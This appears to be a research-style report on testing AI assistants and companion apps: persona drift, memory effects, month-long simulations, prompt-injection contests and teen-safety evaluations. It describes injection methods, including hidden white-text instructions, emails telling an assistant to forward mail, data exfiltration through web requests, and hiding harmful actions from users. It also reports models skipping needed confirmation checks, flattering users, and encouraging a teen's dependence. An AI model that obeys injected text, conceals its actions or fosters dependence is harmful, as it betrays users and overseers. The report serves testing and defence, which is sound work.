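A system prompt usually stays the same length while the conversation after it grows. A 500-word system prompt makes up half the text after 500 words of chat and 1% after 49,500. One hypothesis in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) is that the original instructions lose influence roughly as their share of the text shrinks, though models don't weigh text simply by length. The paper cites work that found significant drift within eight rounds. It also suggests that sycophancy may make drift worse.

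How far a model drifts from its usual persona depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had GPT-5 play the user in 100 conversations with Qwen 3 32B in each of four areas, and measured how closely Qwen's internal states matched its usual assistant persona. The states stayed close to that persona in coding and writing conversations. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, though nobody was attempting a jailbreak.

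*ContextEcho* (2026) did find substantial drift in coding, but in much longer sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. Across 23 models from ten organisations, neither the developer nor the level of reasoning predicted how much a model would drift. Many apps shorten an overlong conversation by replacing older parts with a summary. This did not reset the persona, and the average change across 169 such events was close to zero. A single reminder of the intended persona largely restored it, which is an easy fix for a developer to try.

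A change of persona isn't necessarily harmful, so Anthropic's tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm are more relevant to testers of companion apps.

| Model | Appropriate, single message with clear risk | Appropriate, multi-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

Opus 4.5's failure rate is 14% in conversation, ten times its 1.4% rate on single messages. Length is only part of the reason, because the multi-turn test also checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing. Still, the three models would have looked nearly equal on single-message scores alone.

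Anthropic ran these tests without a system prompt. In June 2026 it reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed them. If system prompts lose influence as conversations grow, testers should check such fixes late in a conversation as well as at the start.

### OpenAI's statement and what followed

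OpenAI acknowledged the problem in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025 after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or after how many messages.

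About a week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the figure is encouraging but doesn't estimate reliability in ordinary use.

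The largest change came in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a separate model writes for rare, high-risk cases. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them in later chats only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained the model to connect warning signs within one conversation. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%. The summaries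 scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so testers should also check what harm a mistaken note could do.

### Saved memories

Ordinary memory features work in much the same way but have a broader purpose. The app extracts notes from a conversation, stores them, and adds some or all of them to the context of the next one. An attacker can get a false or malicious note into the store, where it remains after the chat that produced it ends. Memory can cause failures even when every note comes from an innocent conversation.

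In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let models write their own notes during harmless chats, then gave them new tasks in fresh sessions, with and without the notes. In one experiment, users described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness rather than advice. With notes from these chats, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22.0% without them. When told that the user had written the weaker of two poems, it preferred that poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. Notes from chats with users who complained of overly gentle feedback had the opposite effect. With those notes, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

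The most dangerous results came when users told the model to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. In later simulated high-stakes tasks, Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases, compared with under 1% without notes. Skipping such checks matters less in a companion app that can only talk than in one that can also make purchases or send messages.

Liang and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. The model may write a note that is broader than what the user said, turning "no need to check with me" about one clean-up into a standing rule. They rated 93% of 599 permission notes as too broad. The model may also apply an accurate record too widely, which happened even when it received the full transcript instead of a note. Notes usually did more damage than transcripts. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found more sycophancy with memory systems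 than with plain chat history, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts the memories. A tester who pastes in old conversations may therefore underestimate the problem.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models ready-made memories and a new question. In 200 cases, memories from one area of life were irrelevant to a question about another, but they distorted the median model's answer in 53%. In another 200, the question called for an objective answer but the memories included the user's beliefs or identity, and the median model deferred to them in about 97%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates on both sets, at 4% and 59%.

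These figures greatly overstate how often memory would cause problems in normal use, because the researchers searched for combinations that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. Their controls show that memory contributes to the failures. Failures fell substantially when the researchers switched memory off, and leakage between topics fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when they swapped in memories from other cases.

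When the researchers admitted only memories that closely matched the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so an app with this strict a filter would get almost no benefit from saving memories.

### A simulated month with a companion

Shen, Li and colleagues ran the most ambitious test of companions over time, published in June 2026 as *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*. They simulated users in four age groups (3–6, 7–13, 14–18 and 19–29) and examined six areas of risk: telling reality from fiction, trust in the AI's authority, emotional dependence, social life, values and behavioural safety. They tested each of the 24 combinations of age group and risk with simulated users of low, moderate and high psychological vulnerability. Across six models, that made 432 trials, each lasting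 30 simulated days with up to seven turns a day.

A simulated day runs as follows:

1. A scriptwriting model proposes three scenes, some ordinary and some meant to provoke the risk under test. A partly random process chooses one, weighing the user's emotions against their self-control.
2. Another model turns numerical scores for traits such as separation anxiety into the user's private thoughts.
3. An actor model reads those thoughts and plays the user, while the tested model plays a companion product suited to the age group. Both receive the three most relevant memories from earlier days.
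4. A director model updates the user's psychological scores, by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

GPT-4.1 then graded each day from 0 (actively harmful) to 4 (safe, with helpful guidance). If a day scored 0 or 1, the model looked back for the reply that had started the problem and subtracted a point from any earlier day that seemed to have led to it. On 100 sample episodes, its grades agreed well with the consensus of three experts (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

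The main claim is that short tests overestimate safety. For each trial, the researchers checked whether the average score so far was at least as high as the score on day 1. By day 30, this was true for an average of 47% of trials across the six models, ranging from 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 55.6% for GPT-4o. The curve flattened at about day 20, so the researchers conclude that a stable estimate needs about 140 turns.

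This measure can't establish that the models got worse. It starts at 100% by definition, because the average on day 1 equals that day's score. If scores fluctuated around a constant level, the day 1 score would be above that level in roughly half of the trials, and in those trials the average would fall below the day 1 score. A trial that starts with a perfect 4 counts as a decline after a single lower score, and its average can never return to 4. The flattening is also expected, because each new day moves a running average less than the one before. A result of 47% is therefore compatible with no deterioration. Comparing average scores in the first and last weeks would be more informative, as would replaying late scenes on a fresh account.

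The average scores are more useful because they don't depend on the comparison with day 1. The models did worst at encouraging young adults' autonomy (1.92 out of 4) and connecting them with other people (2.06). Their overall average was lowest with young adults (2.64), followed by the youngest children (2.91), and was about 3.17 with the two middle groups. Different actor models played different age groups, which may explain some of these gaps.

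When adolescents tested the limits of intimacy, all six models scored lower with moderately vulnerable users than with less or more vulnerable ones. The researchers suggest that open distress triggers safeguards that subtler hints do not. Weaknesses around emotional dependence tended to appear early, so a short test can catch many of them.

### Cost and realism

The full experiment involved about 90,720 exchanges, while a single-turn test of the same 432 conditions would need only 432. Running it as long unbroken chats would have taken even more computation. If a model reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn, a chat of n turns requires it to process n(n+1)/2 exchanges, or 22,155 for 210 turns. Shen and colleagues seem to have avoided most of this by carrying only selected memories from one day to the next. But this made their month a series of short chats linked by memory, so the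 experiment can't show what happens in one conversation that runs for hours.

A small company can test more cheaply by continuing real conversations from the middle, as Anthropic did, which tests whether a model can recover without generating the earlier turns. It can also insert saved memories into short tests. Pulipaka and colleagues found that memory failures were about as common in a single turn as at the end of a longer conversation, so short tests may catch many of the problems that longer ones would.

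A simulated month may not resemble a real one. The simulated user sleeps badly, loses a job or hears what friends think of the app only if the script includes it. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that simulations may stereotype people and miss the open-ended ways their behaviour changes. The simulated user is also a language model, so it may drift too. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) warns that a simulated patient may become more agreeable over long runs, which a tester could mistake for recovery. The results in *SimAI* (2026) are somewhat reassuring, because prolonged chats with 42 simulated vulnerable users produced failures like those psychologists had found through role-play. But role-play is also a simulation, and the paper leaves comparison with real users to future work.

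Studies of real users support the concern. *Beyond Her* (2026) found that role-play companions could bring short-term relief while masking longer-term deterioration, and that vulnerable users' risky behaviour was less stable over time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) warns that harmful reliance can form quickly enough to endanger participants, which limits how far researchers can let such a study run. Simulating months of conversation is therefore useful for finding failures, but not for estimating how many users will experience them.

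### Daily companions and single songs

Drift matters most in apps that people use every day. Someone who sends a companion app 30 messages a day will have sent 900 within a month, and the app may have saved notes from any of them. These conversations are also often personal, as were the therapy-like ones in which *The Assistant Axis* found strong drift. A late failure may do more harm than an early one, because by then the user may trust the app more and talk to other people less.

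A music generator that turns one prompt into one song offers little opportunity for these attacks, because it has no earlier replies to build on and no long conversation in which its instructions could lose influence. Testers would probably learn more from trying different framings and repeated generations. None of these experiments tested a music generator, so this is an inference from how the mechanisms work. It would no longer hold if the app let users revise lyrics line by line in a chat, where they could escalate in small steps, or if it remembered their preferences, so that a saved note from one song could affect the next.

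## Public contests and company tests of prompt injection

Saved notes can distort a chatbot's answers because the model reads them together with everything else in its context. Prompt injection exploits the same design, since text from a web page enters the same context as the system prompt and the user's message. Developers can label each part and train the model to give the system prompt more weight than a web page, but this learned behavior can fail. Database software, by contrast, can keep commands strictly separate from customers' names, so nobody can issue a command by registering under a name that contains one.

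*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the browser company Brave, traces the weakness to the mixing of developers' instructions with other people's data. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, states that language models cannot distinguish data from instructions. "Cannot reliably distinguish" would fit the test results better, since the stronger models ignore injected instructions most of the time in most tests.

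Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect injection. The distinction matters because a user who injects instructions directly is usually attacking the company, while an indirect injection usually harms the user, who may never see it.

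### From a web page to an action

Suppose someone asks a browser assistant to summarise a recipe for banana bread.

1. The assistant opens a recipe page.
2. The app adds the page's text to the model's context. The text includes a line, in white letters on a white background, that asks AI assistants to mention the author's cat.
3. The model writes its summary. If it treats the line as part of the page, it leaves the cat out. If it treats the line as an instruction, the cat goes in.
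4. The user reads a good summary with an odd remark about a cat.

The cat does no harm because this assistant has no data to steal and can only talk. The risk changes if the assistant can also read the user's email and send messages. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of messages. An attacker can send that email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every assistant that reads it and follows the instruction.

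Serious theft therefore needs private data, a way for the attacker's text to get in and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them helps a lot, but the way out is easy to overlook. In *The Summer of Johann*, a blog post about a series of such attacks, Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen data in the request itself. Even a link preview can let the attacker's text in. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put instructions into the titles and snippets that an app automatically fetches for previews, and got an assistant to send out private context without the user noticing.

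Browser assistants have all three ingredients almost by definition. They read pages written by strangers, often while the user is logged in to other sites, and Anthropic notes that they can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Consumer products do fail this way. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher's web page made the Grok assistant send out users' chats and personal data, and that the attack still worked in August, two months after Grok's developer learned of the flaw.

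### Singapore's 2026 challenge

IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a January 2026 event in Singapore where more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI apps leak secrets. Partner institutes nominated the participants, who included linguists and sociologists as well as security specialists. After a training session, they had three hours for seven tasks in English and the same seven in a language of their own country. The participants used 12 regional languages: Burmese, Chinese, Filipino, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Khmer, Korean, Lao, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese.

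Each task was a simulated app with a hidden string of text, and participants scored by extracting it.

| App | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Chatbot with almost no protection | Easy |
| Chatbot with strict instructions, a keyword filter and a second model watching for leaks | Easy |
| Vending-machine assistant that could sell drinks | Easy |
| Programming assistant that ran code | Medium |
| Research assistant that summarised web pages | Medium |
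| File assistant with restricted commands and folders | Hard |
| Invoice processor that read images | Hard |

Most of this was direct injection. The invoice task was a clear case of indirect injection, in which an image contained an instruction that the model could read but people couldn't see. The two medium tasks also depended on ordinary security mistakes. For example, the programming assistant had far too much access to the computer it ran on, and making the model resistant to every deceptive prompt would not have fixed that.

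Everyone solved at least one task in English and one in their regional language, but only six people solved all seven in both. IMDA sorted the attempts into four techniques and reported these success rates:

| Technique | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording whose intent the app misses in that language | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spelling, encoding or formatting | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority or local custom | 38% | 26% |
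| Presenting the request as some other task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that the apps were more vulnerable in regional languages to most techniques. That is true of three of the four techniques, but one of those gaps is only one percentage point, and appeals to authority and custom worked better in English. The strongest support comes from unusual spelling and encoding. Even there, the comparison is imperfect because participants attempted the same seven tasks in both languages and could reuse in one what they had learned in the other. IMDA also says the English apps effectively identified the intent behind differently worded requests, which overstates their performance given the 48% success rate.

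IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a short account of the first observations, describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the secret out of an app in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. In the full report, however, the same Khmer question failed against one copy of an app and succeeded against another that differed only in its secret, so some of the contrast between the languages may be luck.

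Local knowledge helped participants find attacks that a translated test set would miss. Singaporean participants found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English, while a Japanese participant succeeded with very formal, official-sounding Japanese. The Vietnamese team finished its easy tasks within 30 minutes, then tried Vietnamese prompts on apps in other languages, such as Malay, with less success. A company that tests its app in only one language may therefore miss weaknesses in the others.

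IMDA recommends repeating each test several times, having native speakers write attacks in each supported language, and checking replies for partial or paraphrased secrets. Its most useful advice is to have ordinary software outside the model check the model's actions. Participants got the vending-machine assistant to sell a drink by falsely claiming that the price had changed. Separate software should have looked up the price and blocked the sale, regardless of the model's output.

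The apps ran on Google's Gemma 3 27B and a version of it that AI Singapore had adapted for the region. Both models are fairly small, and several of the apps were deliberately weak, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a large commercial assistant would leak.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs much larger contests online. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 of them and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. In March and April 2025, it held one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes this contest, in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated settings. They had to make an assistant break its rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records or buying a gun for a user identified to it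 as 14.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, a success rate of 3.4%. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which is higher because it is measured per user session, and one session can contain several attempts.

Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. Participants chose their own routes, so differences in who tried each one could explain part of the gap. But the gap is very large, and it appears within each kind of violation that has both figures. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A company that tests only what users type would miss the route that succeeded more often.

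Attacks succeeded against every model at least once in every setting. Zou and colleagues then replayed a selection of the successful attacks, and most models violated most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. Larger or more capable models were not consistently safer.

The successor contest, described by Dziemian and colleagues, covered only indirect injection and added a new condition that the assistant hide the harmful action from the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email makes an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the inbox summary. The contest had a $40,000 prize pool and drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Attackers still succeeded at least once against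 Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

The attacks that beat the most robust model, Opus 4.5, also transferred best to other models. They succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, whereas none of the replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. This suggests that a small company could benefit from collecting attacks that have beaten the most robust models, even if its own app uses a cheaper one.

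### Prizes and rules

Prize money buys a lot of skilled effort, but it also influences which attacks people try. The 2025 contest rewarded speed and the number of successes, among other things, so participants had good reason to reuse whatever worked. In the successor contest, one template worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a copy with one altered word still counted as a new attack. They also found that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. A contest's success rate therefore partly reflects how quickly participants found and shared an effective technique.

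The concealment rule changes the numbers even more. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the contest's conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the reply met the conditions in about 24% of such cases, so its 0.5% would have been roughly 2% without the rule. Concealed attacks are worse for users, but an attack that the assistant admits to can still do harm, such as leaking someone's private messages.

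Other rules made the attacks easier or harder than in real life. Participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew which action to aim for, advantages a stranger on the internet usually wouldn't have. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't respond to what the assistant did. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That seems too strong, because the rates average over all attempts, including clumsy ones, and a skilled attacker would do better.

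Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model from Reflection AI, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The largest contest so far, IPI Black, began in October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Contestants attack assistants in software that companies ship, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of earlier rounds.

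Finding people to enter is getting harder. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer in the original contests was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Setting up an attack on an assistant that uses tools takes more technical knowledge, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

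### Rates that companies report

In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a test of browser use in its product Claude Cowork. The test covered 110 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each.

| Model | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Scenarios breached, no injection safeguards | Scenarios breached, full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 0 |
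| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0 |

The full safeguards check the model's input for injected instructions and block dangerous actions in its output, so an attack has to get past both defenses.

These results are impressive, but zero breaches in 110 scenarios is still compatible with a true breach rate of up to 2.7%. This is the same calculation that gives 59 trials without a breach as the number needed to rule out a 5% rate with 95% confidence. Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the newer ones. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed test sets suggest, as Anthropic warns.

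Test results depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. Anthropic's coding tests use an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without injection safeguards, the usual version succeeded in 9% of attempts against Fable 5.1. A new version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 57%. Safeguards reduced that to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test far more favorable to the attacker than real conditions, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it is scored on.

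One safeguard seems to have made injection easier. When a filter detects a possible cybersecurity or biology request, Fable 5.1 passes the request to an older model. In the browser test without injection safeguards, this happened in about 16% of attempts, but those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of attempts after a handover and under 1% of the others. The attempts that triggered the filter may have differed in other ways, so the older model may not explain the whole gap. Still, testers should check which model produced each response.

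Success against Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, rose steeply with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that when the model was operating a computer screen without safeguards, a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, success without safeguards would have been about 98% likely after 20 attempts. Some scenarios evidently resisted almost every attempt, so a tester would learn more from adding scenarios than from repeating attempts on the same few.

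Fable 5.1 did much better in Anthropic's September test of the same kind of task. After 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, the attacker had succeeded in two, with or without injection safeguards. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 matches 11 breaches in 14 scenarios, so the two tests may well have used the same scenarios.

The same model can score differently when the test changes. In July, according to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a benchmark that Gray Swan builds from its contests. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. By then, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the safeguards Anthropic ran during the test had also changed. In the September version, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for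 Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

Cross (2026) reports in a news article, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The failure rates would then be 0.01% and 2.87%, making indirect injection the more dangerous route, as in the 2025 contest. The 2.87% can't be compared with Anthropic's figures without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and what counted as a success.

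In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that no AI system able to act on a user's behalf was secure against prompt injection (quoted in Willison, 2025). Attack success rates have since fallen a long way, at least for some models. But the underlying cause remains, and OpenAI has conceded that injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Gray Swan, several universities and other organisations, argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce the important limits outside it. The browser results support this, because the full safeguards cut failure rates to zero or nearly zero in four models whose rates had been quite different.

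### What an injection could reach

None of these contests included a companion app or a music generator, so testers have to infer those products' exposure to prompt injection from what each one can read and do.

Outsiders have few ways to attack a companion app that handles only the user's own messages. The user can inject instructions directly, but this will mostly expose the system prompt or get the character to misbehave in a private chat. Outsiders have more ways to attack once the app opens links, reads files or loads characters written by other users. For example, a user might share an article about grief that contains a hidden instruction, which could make the companion recommend a product or discourage the user from seeing friends. The user would have little reason to suspect the article, because the words would come from a character they trust.

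Saved memory makes prompt injection more dangerous. The notes may cover someone's health, sex life or personal crises, so an attacker has much more to steal, and an injected note could affect later chats. If the app can also browse, it could send those notes to a stranger in a web request. Testers could plant a harmless made-up fact in the memory of a test account, have the companion read a page they control, and check whether the fact leaves the app. They should check the record of outgoing requests as well as the reply, since the reply may look normal even if the fact has leaked.

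Prompt injection can do much less harm in a music generator without tools than in a browser assistant. The generator takes a description, lyrics or audio and returns a song. Someone could paste in lyrics from a website that contain a hidden instruction, but the likely result is a spoiled song, which the user can discard. The generator cannot read an inbox or send data elsewhere. A few quick checks of whether uploaded lyrics or audio can override the system prompt would probably be enough, whatever a bounty programme might pay for the finding. A generator that could open links, search a user's cloud storage or publish songs from their account would need the same tests as a browser assistant.

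## Tests of companion apps with simulated users

Most of the failures that worry testers of companion apps involve only the user and the app, unlike prompt injection, in which a third party plants an instruction. To find these failures, testers record how the app responds to simulated users, who are people or AI models playing a defined character, such as a 13-year-old in distress or a 68-year-old widow.

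Many of these tests cover general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. Companies market chatbots like ChatGPT mainly for homework and answering questions, but Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, on the website of Virginia's Division of Legislative Services, concludes that policymakers gain nothing by separating the two kinds of product, because the risks come from technology and design features they share. Testers still have a reason to separate them, because their failure rates can differ widely.

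### Six risks, mostly without an attacker

The most urgent risk is a missed crisis, in which a user shows signs of suicidal intent, an eating disorder or psychosis and the app does too little. An app can recognise these signs and still respond inadequately. In *Child AI Safety*, Mock and Parham (2026), of the testing company Vals AI, describe a comparison in which every model recognised a teenager's explicit suicide disclosure. Some then gave only a vague referral, while others asked about immediate danger and helped the teenager reach a real person.

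Sexual or romantic role-play with minors is the most publicised risk. In April 2025, Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions, and its testers could easily start sexual role-play (Fortune, 2025). In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and found complaints that companions drifted into romance or sex when the user didn't want it.

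The same posts describe emotional dependence. People found comfort in their companions, but some withdrew from friends or fell behind at school. People felt guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards the companion even when they knew it was artificial, so reminding users that they are talking to an AI may not help much. Dependence is worse if the app pressures people to stay when they try to leave.

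A companion can also reinforce delusions, for instance by agreeing with a user who sees secret messages in everyday coincidences. This is an extreme case of a more general problem: people usually want warmth and agreement from a companion, so the app can do harm by behaving as usual towards a user who is at risk. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Character.AI with nine simulated people in 25 scenarios and found that 35.7% of the app's replies were harmful. Harm was most frequent when the app responded with support and mirroring to someone who had expressed a risky intention (60.3%), and open hostility was not the main cause.

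The last risk is that users disclose intimate data. Contract workers who review conversations with Meta's chatbots say that people volunteer personal details, including their real names (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

Some tests involve a hostile user. In March 2026, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN used two accounts registered to 13-year-olds to ask ten chatbots for help with violent attacks. Eight of the ten gave it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, and Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. Failures like these are fairly easy to recognise in a transcript, but supportive replies to someone they could harm are harder for both people and machines to spot. *AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) tested 20 judge models on 2,123 real Replika conversations that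 users had posted on Reddit. The judges could be effective at spotting explicit harm but had limited success with implicit harm.

### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and interface features that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media had just spent five weeks testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it could rerun the same prompts after the launch. Its October report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them sent before the launch, and rates ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but the testers also treated it as a friend, a confidant and a romantic interest.

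For the crisis tests, three psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. They chose 201, which testers sent from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
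| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that the psychiatrists considered necessary. It fell short of the assessors' 95% pass mark on three of the five harms they regard as most severe: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that reflect impaired reality. It failed in these areas because it did not direct the simulated teenagers to help often enough, though it generally did not help them hurt themselves.

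The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, about 20 prompts, is less likely to be chance, and the changes on some topics were much larger than the average. The share of replies that named a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 64% to 32% on psychosis prompts, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource on 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. A developer who responded to the overall fall by adding hotlines everywhere would make these unnecessary referrals more common.

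ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch, a change that a judge looking only for phone numbers would have missed. The share of replies to the 201 prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all to 13%. Many of the earlier questions were safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint, and without them ChatGPT has less chance of finding out how much danger someone is in.

The teen mode may not have caused the changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and September, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. The testers scored each reply separately, so a reply could count as lacking a hotline even if ChatGPT had named one earlier in the conversation. Nobody calculated how often two testers agreed. These weaknesses affect the before-and-after comparison more than the finding that many replies in September contained no referral.

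Several protections held. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in both periods. It would not give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie count or help her hide symptoms from her mother, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that a year earlier, another watchdog had found that ChatGPT would tell 13-year-olds how to conceal an eating disorder. The two groups used different prompts, but the contrast suggests that OpenAI has made more progress on refusing dangerous requests than on recognizing users who need help.

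The protections were weaker when the simulated teenager approached a subject indirectly. ChatGPT turned down declarations of love, but answered as a partner when a tester's question assumed they were a couple. It said it would not act out a violent scene, then continued the scene. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in minors, yet its replies to 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up were mostly the same as before the launch. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much she talked to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Similarly, in Mock and Parham's tests, models often kept a boundary when a teenager asked outright for a therapist or a romantic partner, but were less consistent when the role developed through coaching, grief support or fiction.

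### OpenAI's response

OpenAI rejects much of this. A spokesperson told Fried (*ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, 2026) that the testing does not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. The two sides disagree most about parental alerts, which OpenAI sends to a linked parent when a teenager's chats suggest serious danger.

Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's, and played four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Each contained explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but none produced an alert. In the wider crisis tests, which ran for weeks, four alerts arrived. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within the hour. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on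 a history of sensitive conversations, not on the severity of what a teenager writes.

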